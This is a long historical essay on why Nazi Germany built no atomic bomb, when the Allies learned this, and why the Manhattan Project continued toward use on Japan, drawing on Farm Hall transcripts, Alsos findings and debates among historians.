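German intelligence picked up only scattered hints of the Manhattan Project (Wellerstein 2013, *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*). An informant in Switzerland once told Heisenberg that the Americans had built a new heavy-water plant. In 1944 an official asked him about a rumour that America had threatened to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden. Heisenberg later gave two accounts of his answer. In one he said it was impossible, and in the other he said it was entirely possible.

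In early 1945 the FBI was running a radio station that the Germans believed belonged to one of their own agents. Berlin used it to ask where America made its heavy water and how its laboratories protected people from neutrons, but asked nothing about separating uranium. The questions suggest that whoever wrote them was trying to build a reactor, at a time when the United States already had large graphite reactors running at Hanford.

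In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov worked out that the Americans must have a secret project because they had stopped publishing on fission. German physicists could have drawn the same conclusion but did not, and they went on believing that they led the world. Allied secrecy worked in this respect, but it also meant that Germany never felt the fear of an American bomb, which might have pushed it into a programme of its own.

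### The night of 6 August 1945

After Germany surrendered, the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and recorded them with hidden microphones. Among them were Heisenberg, Hahn, Weizsäcker, Diebner and Harteck. A British officer told Hahn about Hiroshima. Hahn was badly shaken and announced the news to the others at dinner, but they did not believe it. Heisenberg suggested that "some dilettante in America" was bluffing. In a passage printed by the American Institute of Physics (1995), Hahn told him that if the news was true, the Germans were "second-raters" and "might as well pack up".

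The BBC's nine o'clock news convinced the German physicists that the Allies had built a bomb, and they began to discuss why they had not built one themselves. Harteck said they could never have employed the tens of thousands of workers the Allies had. Heisenberg said that in 1942 they would not have had "the moral courage" to recommend that the government employ 120,000 men on a bomb. Weizsäcker said the physicists had not wanted to succeed "on principle". Hahn answered that he did not believe that, though he was thankful they had failed. Erich Bagge, one of the younger men, later told Diebner in private that Weizsäcker's claim was absurd, and that it might be true of Weizsäcker himself but not of everyone.

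That same evening Heisenberg tried to explain to Hahn how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, and arrived at tons. *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present* (Meyer and Schwarz, 2015) reconstructs his reasoning. He pictured a neutron moving in random steps of about six centimetres. Splitting a kilogram of uranium takes about 80 doublings, and after 80 random steps a neutron is typically √80 × 6, or about 54, centimetres from where it began. He took this as the radius of the bomb. A ball of uranium that size weighs more than 12 tonnes. His mistake was to require the whole chain of 80 generations to stay inside the ball. A chain reaction can grow even if many neutrons escape, as long as each generation is larger than the last. Eight days later Heisenberg gave his colleagues a lecture with a proper calculation, which gave a radius of 6.2 centimetres and a mass of about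 19 kilograms.

Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, concluded in *The German Uranium Project* (2000) that someone who could not calculate the critical mass in 1945 had not worked on bombs during the war. Meyer and Schwarz think Heisenberg was simplifying for Hahn, who was a chemist. Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), attributes much of the confusion to sparse news reports and a desperate wish not to have been outdone. Hahn objected that evening that Heisenberg had once told him that very little uranium-235 was needed, which suggests that Heisenberg had previously had a better figure in mind. But Bethe's main inference seems right, because anyone who had spent the war designing a bomb would have known the number. Heisenberg reached a reasonable figure in about a week, which shows that the theory was within his reach and that he had never had to work it out.

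The transcripts survive only in English translation, and there are some signs that the scientists suspected there were microphones. They were also deciding what to tell the world about their work for Hitler, which is a good reason to distrust what they said about their motives. It is harder to believe they were faking their ignorance, because they hoped the Allies would value their expertise.

### Why there was no German bomb programme

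The idea that the scientists held back for moral reasons grew out of Weizsäcker's remark. In *Brighter than a Thousand Suns*, Robert Jungk was inclined to accept their claim that they had failed deliberately, according to a student paper from the University of California, Santa Barbara. Thomas Powers went further in *Heisenberg's War* (1993), writing that Heisenberg had not merely let the project die but "killed it". Some evidence supports this view. Heisenberg refused Speer's cyclotrons and helped prevent the removal of Niels Bohr's cyclotron from Copenhagen. In 1941 Weizsäcker drafted a patent that included a plutonium bomb, but the version his institute resubmitted that November did not mention a weapon.

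But the patent also shows that Weizsäcker was willing to claim a bomb as an invention. In March 1941 he visited Copenhagen and reported to the army on what Bohr knew, adding that he had encouraged Bohr to believe the Germans were not working on fission. In February 1942 Heisenberg told an audience of politicians and officers that uranium-235 would be an explosive "of unimaginable potency". He would hardly have said this if he had been trying to keep the idea from them.

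Popp and de Klerk defend a subtler version, in which the scientists and even Army Ordnance avoided any success that might lead Hitler to demand a bomb. They point out, for example, that Harteck needed at least 12 tonnes of uranium oxide in 1940 to test a pile that used dry ice to slow the neutrons, but Diebner and Heisenberg sent him 185 kilograms. They find such failures too consistent to be a coincidence. But a badly coordinated, low-priority project would fail in much the same way, and nobody has found an order or agreement to go slowly. There is better evidence that the scientists were afraid to promise a bomb, whatever they thought of Hitler. Abraham Esau, who ran the project for part of the war, warned colleagues not to talk too much about a bomb unless they wanted to spend years behind barbed wire. Bagge said at Farm Hall that if they had spent ten billion marks and failed, all the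 physicists would have lost their heads.

Other writers blame bad physics. Goudsmit concluded in 1947 that the Germans had not understood how a bomb works. The historian Paul Lawrence Rose argued in 1998 that Heisenberg had believed since 1940 that a bomb needed tons of uranium-235, and that he would certainly have built one if he could. Jeremy Bernstein, a physicist who edited the Farm Hall transcripts, also thinks the Germans lacked the basic physics. Meyer and Schwarz checked Rose's claim against Heisenberg's 1939 report, which contains a formula for a uranium ball with a neutron source at its centre. The number of neutrons escaping, divided by the number the source supplies, is 1/cos(R/l), where R is the ball's radius and l is a length that describes how neutrons spread through uranium. This ratio grows without limit as R approaches the critical radius, about 1.57 times l. So Heisenberg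 had the means to estimate the size of a bomb, and Meyer and Schwarz say that Rose misread the formula. The army's figure of 10 to 100 kilograms also counts against Rose. But the Germans had nothing like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, and without one the army had no solid basis for a decision to build.

Mark Walker, the leading historian of the project, attributes the outcome to economic and military judgement. Germany did not need a new kind of weapon while it was winning, and could not wait for one after the war turned. He thinks the scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had, and that whether they "tried" to build a bomb depends on what one means by trying. Reed (2025), reviewing Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, lists poor coordination, low priority and limited resources among the causes of the failure. Popp and colleagues, including Reed, sharply reject the idea that the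 scientists worked as hard as they could, and say there was no failed German bomb project because none ever started. But they agree with Walker that the state never attempted a bomb.

Walker's account best explains the decisions of 1942, because it fits the army's nine-month rule and Speer's conclusion without assuming a secret plan or an elementary blunder. It explains less well why almost no German physicist worked out the theory of a bomb out of curiosity. Fear, reluctance and Heisenberg's dominance may all have played a part in that. On any of these accounts, Compton was wrong to infer from what the Germans knew that they would build bombs.

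### Claims of a German test

Rainer Karlsch, a German historian, claimed in *Hitlers Bombe* (2005) that Diebner's group tested a nuclear device in Thuringia in March 1945, killing several hundred prisoners. He said the device used shaped explosives to compress a small amount of enriched uranium and fusion material. He relied on documents from Russian archives and on eyewitness statements, some made two decades later. In their joint article, Karlsch and Walker concede that it is unclear whether the device worked. They also say it was nothing like the Hiroshima bomb and could not have won the war.

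Rider claims much more in *Forgotten Creators of the German Atomic Bomb*, including that Germany had a large secret programme with designs for bombs of tens of kilotons, and that it set off test explosions on the Baltic coast in October 1944, in Poland in November 1944 and in Thuringia in March 1945. He argues that the Alsos mission, which searched Germany for nuclear work as the Allies advanced, missed important sites, that the ten men at Farm Hall were a small sample, and that the best evidence may still be classified. Some of his doubts about Farm Hall are fair, and Wellerstein shares them, but gaps in the record are not evidence of a bomb.

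Most historians reject both claims because a bomb needs kilograms of uranium-235 or plutonium, and nobody has shown where Germany could have made them. Rider lists mines and processing sites, but ore is only the raw material. Germany seized hundreds of tonnes of uranium oxide in Belgium and used none of it in its nuclear research. Its work on separating uranium-235 never got beyond experiments, and it had no reactor to make plutonium. Popp and colleagues call Karlsch's devices "impossible bombs". In early 1945, Berlin also asked its supposed agent how American laboratories shielded themselves from neutrons. It would not have needed to ask this if Germany had exploded a bomb the previous October, as Rider claims.

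## When did the Allies learn that the German project was small?

The answer depends on whose knowledge one means and how much evidence that person wanted. British intelligence concluded at the end of 1943 that the German project was making no real progress, and may have had good reason to think so eighteen months earlier. By June 1944 Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, was speaking of the race in the past tense. Scientists travelling with the Allied armies found strong written evidence the following winter, but Groves seems to have been fully convinced only when Germany collapsed in the spring of 1945.

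### What Britain may have known in 1942

Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian who worked for the scientific publisher Springer, spied for Britain's MI6. Watson (2018), in *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed*, writes that Rosbaud joined a group of German physicists in a Berlin restaurant in early June 1942, just after they had met with Speer. There he learned that Germany would not go ahead with a bomb, and he flew to Oslo to get the news to London through the Norwegian resistance.

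Watson describes other reports from that summer. Three German physicists visiting the Norwegian heavy-water plant told the resistance that Germany was not working on a bomb. A senior Norwegian at the plant reported that its heavy water went to only two addresses, a research institute in Berlin and a quinine factory in Leipzig. In London R. V. Jones, who ran British scientific intelligence, noticed that German journals had begun to print papers on fission. The papers covered work from 1940 and 1941 but had been submitted only between February and April 1942. Jones inferred that Germany had kept the research secret while it considered a bomb and had then given up the idea.

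If all this reached London when Watson says it did, it arrived within weeks of Compton's warning that Germany might have bombs in 1943 and about six months before Roosevelt approved the production plants. Watson says the British kept it from Washington, partly to protect their sources and partly because some officials feared that the news would weaken the Allied effort.

The evidence for this is thin. Watson's article cites no documents. The main account of Rosbaud's spying is Arnold Kramish's book *The Griffin* (1986), and *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects*, by the physicist Harry Lustig, calls its revelations "thinly documented". In a later letter published by the American Physical Society, Lustig nevertheless wrote that there was good evidence that Rosbaud reported the decision in 1942. Rosbaud's family went to court to obtain any file MI6 had on him, but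 MI6 would not say whether it had one. In April 2008 the court rejected the complaint in a single line, after a closed hearing that only MI6 and its lawyers attended.

Rosbaud's report, if he made it, was correct. But it was second-hand news of a decision that Hitler could reverse, so it would have justified serious doubt about a German bomb rather than certainty that there was none. Even that doubt would have been useful to Washington in the summer of 1942, when it had not yet committed to building the factories.

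### Two readings of the same silence

Groves took control of American atomic intelligence in the summer of 1943. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, describes how Robert Furman, the officer who ran the work for him, asked American physicists what to look for. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, advised him to locate the leading German scientists and to watch for purchases of uranium, graphite, beryllium and heavy water. He also suggested looking for large plants that used a conspicuous amount of power and testing rivers downstream of suspicious sites for radioactivity.

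These were sensible tests, but Groves and Oppenheimer each had a reason to distrust them. Oppenheimer told Furman that a German might find a way to separate uranium in his "kitchen sink". Groves thought the Germans could make plutonium more quickly than the Americans if they ignored safety and exposed Jewish prisoners to the radiation. Both men were trying not to assume that the Germans would work the way the Americans did. But if a rival might use some unknown and much easier method, failing to find his factories is only weak evidence that his project is small.

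The Americans also explained away the evidence that had persuaded Jones. They concluded that Germany was publishing papers on fission to make the Allies think it had lost interest. They took the lack of reports about a German bomb as a sign of exceptional secrecy, and the many reports about German rockets made the silence about uranium seem more sinister. According to Watson, the British drew the opposite conclusion. Decoded German messages had a great deal about rockets, submarines and new aircraft but nothing about an atomic bomb, which suggested to them that there was no such project.

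The British reading of the silence was better, even without hindsight. Silence was to be expected if there was no project, whereas hiding a large one would have taken much better secrecy than the Germans managed for their rockets. The comparison is imperfect because people on the ground could watch rocket tests but not the work inside a factory.

By the end of 1943 the British had concluded that the German programme was not a serious one, and they told the Manhattan Project so. They could follow Heisenberg's movements too easily for a serious programme, and they saw no attempt to build an industry. But Niels Bohr reached the United States that December and told Furman about Heisenberg's 1941 visit to Copenhagen. Bohr later wrote that Heisenberg had left him convinced that Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons, and he may have told Furman the same.

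### Groves's letter and Stimson's briefings

Groves replied to the British view on 17 January 1944, in a letter to Field Marshal Sir John Dill, Britain's senior military representative in Washington. Wellerstein prints the main passage on his blog, Restricted Data. Groves agreed that Germany was unlikely to use an atomic weapon and that the British evidence, which he called "indirect and negative", supported this. But he wrote that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion" while there were definite possibilities that the British were wrong. He first wanted two things "explained away": repeated reports that Germany had enough raw material, and its scientists' early interest in the problem.

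The next month Stimson told a few congressmen that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". In June he told some of the same men that "we had been in a serious race with Germany", and that the Germans had probably been ahead at the beginning. Bush, who was there, said that the Americans were probably well ahead by then, and he linked this to the heavy bombing of German industry. Both accounts come from Bush's notes, and a change of tense is only slight evidence of what Stimson believed, but it fits the rest of the record. The Allies made no great discovery about Germany between February and June, so the fear probably faded because months passed without a sign of a German bomb.

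The congressmen could not check what Stimson told them, although it helped to justify a great deal of spending. According to Patterson (1945), a memo by the under secretary of war, the money came from appropriations for the Army Corps of Engineers and for "Expediting Production". When the army asked for more, its officials explained the large sums to a House subcommittee in secret session and only in general terms.

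Most of the scientists knew less than Stimson did. On 28 February 1944, in notes for a *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, Szilard wrote that the United States had "presumably lost" its early lead. Decades later, Seaborg told the researcher Arjun Makhijani that, as far as he could recall, he and his colleagues had expected Germany to be the bomb's target until Germany surrendered. But by the end of 1944, some people at Los Alamos, including Rotblat, had learned that there was no longer a race.

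### How Alsos worked and what it found

John Lansdale, who ran security and intelligence under Groves, had the idea for the Alsos mission in mid-1943. He thought the Allies could be reasonably sure about German work only if they reached the laboratories before retreating Germans destroyed the papers or Allied soldiers looted them. The mission collected information on all kinds of military research so that its interest in uranium would not stand out.

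In London, Major Tony Calvert drew up lists of German physicists, laboratories, metal refineries, pump makers and power plants. He crossed off a site only when he had proof that it had no part in atomic work. Boris Pash, the mission's military commander, went in with the first troops to secure buildings and people. Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist who knew many of the German physicists personally, followed with the scientists. He described himself as "expendable" and knew nothing about the progress of the American bomb, so he could not reveal it if the Germans caught him.

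At first the mission learned little. After it had spent months in Italy, the physicist James Fisk described its evidence as "indirect and for the most part negative", almost the same words Groves had used to Dill. In Paris in August 1944, Joliot said he thought the Germans had made little progress, but Goudsmit decided that Joliot knew nothing about events in Germany. In Brussels in September, the mission learned that a Belgian mining company had sent Germany more than 1,000 tons of refined uranium since 1940. This seemed to confirm one of Groves's two worries, that Germany had enough raw material.

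Pash entered Strasbourg on 25 November 1944 and found the physicists' homes empty. The next day he bluffed the director of the city's hospital into showing him an atomic laboratory, where Rudolf Fleischmann and five other scientists were posing as medical staff. They told him almost nothing. Weizsäcker had left the city, but his papers were still there. Many accounts say Goudsmit concluded in November that the German project was small, but Houghton writes that he did not reach Strasbourg until 3 December.

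The most useful papers were ordinary letters and notes between colleagues, which showed that in August 1944 the Germans were still some way from a chain reaction and had not separated any useful amount of uranium-235. Goudsmit thought they had got about as far as the Americans had in 1940. According to secret assessments quoted in The Concord Review's *A German Bomb* (2023), the enemy had made "practically no progress". The letters were much harder to dismiss as a trick than the journals, because the writers had not meant the Allies to see them.

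Bush was in France at the time and accepted the finding at once. Eisenhower's chief of staff, Walter Bedell Smith, asked him whether the armies should attack faster, even if that meant heavier casualties, to finish the war before Germany could use a bomb. Bush told Smith that Eisenhower could take a couple more years if he needed them.

Groves and Furman were not ready to rely on it. Later in December they sent Moe Berg, a former baseball catcher who worked for the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime spy agency, to a lecture by Heisenberg in Zurich. Berg carried a pistol and had orders to kill Heisenberg if he became convinced that Germany was close to a bomb. The lecture had nothing to do with bombs, and afterwards Berg heard Heisenberg say that Germany had almost certainly lost the war. Berg did not shoot him.

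Houghton believes that Berg's visit removed any remaining doubt. Wellerstein thinks one man's impression could not have satisfied Groves, and he is supported by what Groves wrote on 16 March 1945, that the Strasbourg material "tends to confirm our conclusion that the Germans are now behind us". Goudsmit also wanted more confirmation, because letters from one circle of physicists could not rule out another group elsewhere in Germany. The Allies could be sure only after they captured the remaining laboratories, materials and scientists that spring.

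Furman had planned to close the mission once it was clear that Germany had made no progress, and on 10 December Goudsmit wrote to his wife that he might be home around Christmas. Instead, Washington gave the mission more staff and equipment. Houghton argues that its main purpose had become to keep German uranium and scientists out of Soviet hands. The mission's survival after Strasbourg therefore does not show that Washington still feared a German bomb.

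Preston says that the Allies learned only shortly before the surrender that there was no threat, but Watson says that Britain knew in 1942. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about how much evidence is enough to count as knowing. The public found out after the war, when, according to Time, Goudsmit told a Senate hearing that leading German physicists had thought atomic weapons were "a hundred years away".

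### What a missing factory should have counted for

Groves was right that negative evidence cannot prove that a project does not exist. But it can make one much less likely, especially if the project would be hard to hide. The American project had 125,000 workers and was too big to hide completely. Patterson noted that members of Congress had heard a good deal about it from their constituents.

A German copy of the Manhattan Project would have been hard to miss, but Oppenheimer had warned that a plant could be hidden among other war factories, and German counter-espionage made spying dangerous. Suppose, then, that if Germany had a bomb industry, the Allies had a one in four chance of missing it through the end of 1943 and a one in five chance of missing it again in 1944, when they were searching harder. Suppose also that letters like those from Strasbourg had a one in ten chance of turning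 up if the industry existed. If it didn't exist, assume that the Allies were certain to detect no industry in either period and that such letters were certain to turn up.

Multiplying the odds of a German bomb industry by each of these chances in turn updates the probability. The example starts with even odds.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if Germany had a bomb industry | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
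|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| No factory found by the end of 1943 | 1 in 4 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| No factory found in 1944 | 1 in 5 | 1 to 20 | about 5% |
| The Strasbourg letters | 1 in 10 | 1 to 200 | about 0.5% |

The figures are invented, but they show that repeated failure to find anything should have lowered the Allies' estimate long before Strasbourg. Oppenheimer's kitchen sink changes the calculation. Suppose one in ten of the possible German projects used a cheap, secret method that no search for factories could detect. By the end of 1944, before the letters, the probability of a German project would then be about 13 per cent instead of 5, and the undetectable kind would account for about two-thirds of it. The letters would lower the probability to about 1.4 per cent, because they reported what the scientists were doing, whatever method they used.

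The Americans also had reason to worry less over time that a small German project could produce a bomb, because by the end of 1944 they had spent about $1.3 billion without finding a cheap way to make one.

### Why Groves's rule could hardly ever say stop

Groves's letter to Dill set a standard that evidence from outside Germany could hardly meet. It cited Germany's uranium and its scientists' early interest in fission. Both facts were true and would stay true whatever Germany did next. The Nuclear Museum similarly says that the United States had to assume the worst unless it had "positive knowledge" to the contrary. In wartime, getting that knowledge meant occupying Germany. Wellerstein points out that the uncertainty was also convenient for Groves, since the possibility of a German bomb could justify almost anything.

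There is a serious case for Groves's caution, because the country could afford to continue and a German bomb might have been catastrophic. At the end of 1943 the project still had about $1.5 billion to spend, or roughly 0.5 per cent of the approximately $300 billion that the United States spent on the war. Suppose that a German monopoly on the bomb would have meant losing the war, that losing was at least as bad as the war's whole cost, and that an American bomb would have prevented it. Then the project was worth continuing if the chance of a German bomb was above about 0.5 per cent. In the example above, the chance at the end of 1943 was still far above that threshold, even if a German project had only a small chance of finishing in time. So Groves could reasonably have kept going in January 1944 while believing that a German bomb was unlikely.

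This calculation can favour stopping, although the threshold falls as the money is spent. By the end of 1944 only about $600 million remained to be spent, which lowers the threshold to about 0.2 per cent. The example's 0.5 to 1.4 per cent would still be above it, but that is the chance that Germany had a project, not the chance that it would finish a bomb before it was defeated. If a project that was still short of a chain reaction had at most one chance in ten of finishing in time, the relevant probability was below 0.15 per cent, and the German threat no longer justified the remaining cost. The calculation also includes only financial costs, not any harm the finished bomb might do.

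Anyone who disputes these numbers can substitute others, but the method requires a stated probability at which the project should stop. Groves gave no such probability in his letter to Dill and asked for the doubts to be removed, however small they were and however little of the war was left.

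## Why did the work go on after the German threat faded?

By the time the Allies were sure that Germany had no bomb, the men running the project already expected to use theirs on Japan. No known document records a decision to change the project's purpose. Between 1943 and 1945, a deterrent against Germany became a weapon for first use against a country that had no bomb, and nobody told most of the scientists. The leaders sincerely wanted to finish the bomb to end the war with Japan sooner. They also worried about Congress and wanted a lead over other countries after the war, and it is hard to tell how much each reason counted.

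### From Germany to Japan

Sachs, who brought Roosevelt Einstein's letter, said that in 1939 Roosevelt summed up the aim as making sure the Nazis did not "blow us up". Wellerstein, who has gone through the little that Roosevelt left on the subject, notes that the production plan Roosevelt approved in June 1942 described the plants and the likely power of a bomb but not what the bomb was for.

The Military Policy Committee held the first recorded discussion of a target on 5 May 1943, with Groves, Bush, Conant and two officers present. Groves wrote in the minutes that most of them favoured dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet at Truk, a naval base in the Pacific. One officer suggested Tokyo. The others wanted the bomb to fall in deep water, so that the enemy could not easily salvage it if it failed to explode. They chose the Japanese because they thought the Germans were more likely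 to learn from a dud.

So the fear of German physics, which had started the project, had become a reason to drop the first bomb somewhere else. Makhijani sees this as a form of deterrence, but Groves recorded only a worry about giving away the secret, not about German retaliation. Makhijani also argues that planners assumed a Japanese target from early on. Wellerstein thinks the discussion was too loose to support that. The discussion was the last item of a long meeting, more than two years before a bomb was ready.

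The following month Bush told Conant that Roosevelt had asked him how the Germans were doing. Bush had answered that nobody really knew and that the Americans might still be behind. He and Roosevelt had also briefly discussed using the bomb on Japan. Bush had tried to explain that "our point of view or our emphasis on the program would shift" if Japan were the target, but he did not think he had got the idea across. He did not write down what the shift would be. He may have meant that Germany called for speed and for a bomb to hold in reserve, while Japan was not in the race. Well over a year before the Allies captured the Strasbourg letters, he saw that a change of target would change the project.

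For a while the two purposes existed side by side. In August 1943 the Military Policy Committee warned that Germany might get a bomb first and that the United States might have to "stand the first punishing blows". Later that year the project chose the B-29, an American bomber that never served in Europe, to carry the bomb. Hewlett and Anderson, the official historians, took this as a sign that Japan was already the target. But the alternative was the British Lancaster, and both Groves and General Arnold, who commanded the air forces, disliked the idea of using a British aircraft. Makhijani also points to the lack of any plan to bomb Germany, although the Military Policy Committee hoped to have a weapon by the autumn of 1944 or the start of 1945. This is weak evidence, because there were no detailed plans for Japan either, and the committee that chose the targets did not meet until 27 April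 1945.

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and initialled a short note rejecting Bohr's suggestion to tell the world about the bomb and seek an agreement to control it. They added that once a bomb was ready, they might use it on Japan "after mature consideration", and should warn the Japanese that the bombing would continue until Japan surrendered. Churchill enclosed a photograph of the note in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)* in 1945, because after Roosevelt's death the American officials responsible had no authenticated copy.

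Roosevelt had still not decided whether to use the bomb on Japan. On 22 September, a few days after the Hyde Park meeting, he asked Bush whether to use it on the Japanese or only test it in America and threaten them with it. In *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, Bush (1944) wrote that he had told the president a threat was useless unless the country could carry it out. He suggested postponing the question, and Roosevelt agreed. Roosevelt died the following April, and Wellerstein's survey includes no later discussion with him about a threat or a demonstration.

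Groves recalled in the 1960s that at the end of December 1944, during the German counter-attack in the Ardennes, Roosevelt asked whether he could use the atomic bomb on Germany too. Groves told him it would be very difficult. Neither Stimson's diary nor Groves's own note of the meeting mentions the exchange, but Wellerstein finds it believable. If Groves remembered correctly, Roosevelt was no longer thinking of the bomb as a deterrent, because he asked about using it on Germany a few weeks after the Alsos scientists had found that Germany had no bomb.

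The new purpose was official by the spring. On 23 April, Groves (1945) wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that the bomb should win the war more quickly and save American lives and money, and that the United States would be much safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons. He also claimed that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". This oversimplifies the record, since Bethe told Makhijani that he, like Seaborg, had believed Germany was the target until it surrendered.

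### Ending the war with Japan

The wish to end the war is the best-documented reason for continuing the work. It predates the doubts about the German threat, so officials did not invent it afterwards to excuse the project. In 1941 the MAUD Committee already expected the bomb to bring decisive results, and American officials were discussing Japanese targets while they still feared a German bomb.

Finishing the bomb also cost little compared with the war. The war cost the United States an average of about $220 million a day, so the $600 million or so left to spend on the bomb at the end of 1944 would have paid for about three days of fighting. The war became cheaper after Germany's surrender, but even at a third of the average daily cost, the bomb would have saved enough to cover the remaining spending if it shortened the war by about eight days.

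This calculation includes only dollars, not the people the bomb would kill or any arms race it might start. It also assumes that the bomb would shorten the war, which historians still dispute. And it supports only finishing the bomb, so a leader who accepted the calculation could still have chosen a demonstration, a warning, or different surrender terms.

### The Soviet Union

Gar Alperovitz has argued since 1965 that Japan was already beaten and that Truman and Stimson used the bomb to restrain the Soviet Union. Michael Krepon (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) replies that post-war politics was bound to influence the two men, but that their main aim was to end a brutal war.

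Several people involved did think about the Soviet Union. Groves reportedly said at a Los Alamos dinner party in March 1944 that the project's purpose was to subdue the Russians. Byrnes, who became Truman's secretary of state, opposed sharing any atomic research with them, according to his biographer David Robertson. On 25 April 1945, Stimson told Truman that no other nation could build the weapon for some years, but that the United States would almost certainly not keep that advantage indefinitely (*Memorandum discussed with the President*, 1945).

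These statements show what leaders hoped to gain from a finished bomb, but not that anyone would have stopped if the Soviet Union had not existed. Leaders wanted a lead before the quarrel with Moscow began. The Military Policy Committee had already written in December 1942 that the United States had to be among the nations with atomic power. That reason would have applied whoever the next rival was, so the surrender of one enemy could not remove it.

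### The money

At times the project used more of the government's highest priority ratings than all other war programmes combined, and Congress did not know what it was for. Truman, then a senator, tried to investigate it in 1944. When the War Department refused, he wrote to Stimson that responsibility for any waste now rested "squarely on the War Department".

On 25 February 1945 Patterson reported to Stimson that members of Congress were growing restless over rumours of waste and expensive housing. Representative Albert Engel was threatening to demand an investigation. Patterson had told Engel and two colleagues that he did not know what the project was himself, but that it was the country's most secret and most important one. He recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of the costs of land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel for the time being.

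A week later Byrnes, then head of the Office of War Mobilization, warned Roosevelt that if the project failed it would face "relentless investigation and criticism". Jack Madigan, a War Department official, had joked that if the project succeeded there would be no investigation, and that if it failed Congress would never investigate anything else.

The officials were clearly afraid of having to explain a failure. This gave them a strong motive to have a working bomb before the war ended, and it helps explain why nobody wanted to slow down after Germany surrendered. It explains the bombing of cities less well, because Byrnes had warned about a project that produced nothing, and a successful test would have answered that warning. But two billion dollars spent on a weapon that nobody used would also have been awkward to defend, and Robertson writes that Byrnes wanted the bomb used quickly to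 "show results".

### The scientists who stayed

Groves tried to keep each worker from knowing more than his own job required. Half a century later, when Makhijani told Bethe about the 1943 minutes, Bethe said he was "amazed" and that the scientists had known nothing of this. David Hawkins, Oppenheimer's assistant and the historian of Los Alamos, remembered no talk of targets among the scientists until well into 1945. Makhijani asks how many would have left if they had known that Japan might be the target, but concedes that the records cannot show this.

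Secrecy explains less about the last months, because Germany's surrender in May 1945 was public. *Thoughts on Making the Bomb* (Lamperti, 2012) collects Robert Wilson's remarks about this. Wilson, who led the experimental physics division at Los Alamos, came from a Quaker, pacifist background and had joined to deter a German bomb. Before the war ended, he organised discussions among the scientists, including one on "the impact of the gadget on civilization" ("the gadget" was their name for the bomb).

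Oppenheimer came to most of these meetings and argued that the work should continue even after Germany's defeat. He said the world had to see the bomb to understand the danger and find ways to control it. Wilson let himself be persuaded. Oppenheimer's argument did not depend on what any enemy was doing, so no intelligence report could weaken it. It called only for showing the bomb to the world, and Wilson later argued with him, unsuccessfully, for a demonstration in an empty place.

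"Nobody slowed up a bit after VE day," Wilson later recalled. He said that he would have liked to stop, given everything he believed in, and could not understand why he had not. Twenty-five years after the first test, he wrote that leaving had never occurred to him when Germany surrendered, and that he regretted not doing so. This seems hard to reconcile with the earlier meetings, but Wilson may have considered the question settled before the surrender and so never reopened it.

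Oppenheimer's brother Frank, also a physicist on the project, gave a similar account in the documentary *The Day After Trinity*. He said they kept working because the machinery had caught them and they were anxious to make the bomb work, not because they understood what it would mean against Japan. Rotblat also thought curiosity was a common motive among his colleagues. All of them were speaking after Hiroshima, and some may have blamed themselves for drifting when they had been convinced at the time. But curiosity and momentum are unflattering motives, which makes these accounts more credible.

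Goudsmit had found the best evidence that the bomb was no longer needed against Germany. Early in 1945 he told a major whom Groves had assigned to accompany him that it was wonderful the Germans had no bomb, because now the Americans would not have to use theirs. The major replied, "if we have such a weapon, we are going to use it".

### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

The strongest organised objections came from the Chicago laboratory, which had largely finished its main work on plutonium. They concerned the use of the bomb, and neither the Franck Report nor Szilard's petition asked for the work to stop.

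In June 1945 a Metallurgical Laboratory committee that was led by James Franck, a refugee physicist, and included Seaborg and Szilard finished the *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), usually called the Franck Report. The committee argued that the bomb could not remain an American secret for more than a few years, because scientists abroad knew the basic facts. Its members thought that without international control, a nuclear arms race was certain to begin once the weapon was revealed, and that the United States would do badly in it because so much of its population and industry was concentrated in a few cities. They also thought that dropping the bomb on Japan without warning would make an agreement harder to reach, so they proposed a demonstration in an uninhabited place, as the Nuclear Museum describes.

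The committee now argued for restraint out of the same fear of a race that had led to building the bomb. Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June to give it to Stimson, but an aide turned him away with a false excuse. The government's panel of scientific advisers, which included Oppenheimer, disagreed with the report and concluded, according to Gosling, that no technical test would make Japan surrender. The panel was considering how to end the current war while Franck's committee was thinking about the next one, so they were partly answering different questions.

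Szilard, who had done more than anyone to start the American work, tried three times to stop the bombing. That spring he took a memorandum to Byrnes, who refused to pass it to Truman. In early July he circulated a petition asking Truman to rule out atomic attacks in the present phase of the war. Fifty-nine people at Chicago signed this version, printed as *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President* (1945), but instead of submitting it, he rewrote it to win more support.

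The final version of *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) is dated 17 July, the day after the Trinity test. Szilard and his co-signers wrote that they had feared an atomic attack on the United States, and that the only defence might be a counter-attack with the same weapon. Germany's defeat, they wrote, had removed this danger. They asked Truman to make the decision on using the bomb himself, and not to use it unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. They warned that a nation which set the precedent of using it might be responsible for "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale". The final version was weaker than the first, since its signatories accepted that the country might in some circumstances be forced to use the bomb.

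Seventy people, including Szilard, signed his petition. They ranged from junior chemists to Wigner, who had driven with Szilard to see Einstein in 1939. Mitchell, in *The First Nuclear Protest*, gives a total of more than 150, which probably includes other versions or signatures from other sites. Oppenheimer opposed the petition at Los Alamos. Groves insisted that it go through official channels and held it up. Neither Truman nor Stimson saw it before Hiroshima, according to the Nuclear Museum's introduction to the *Szilard Petition*.

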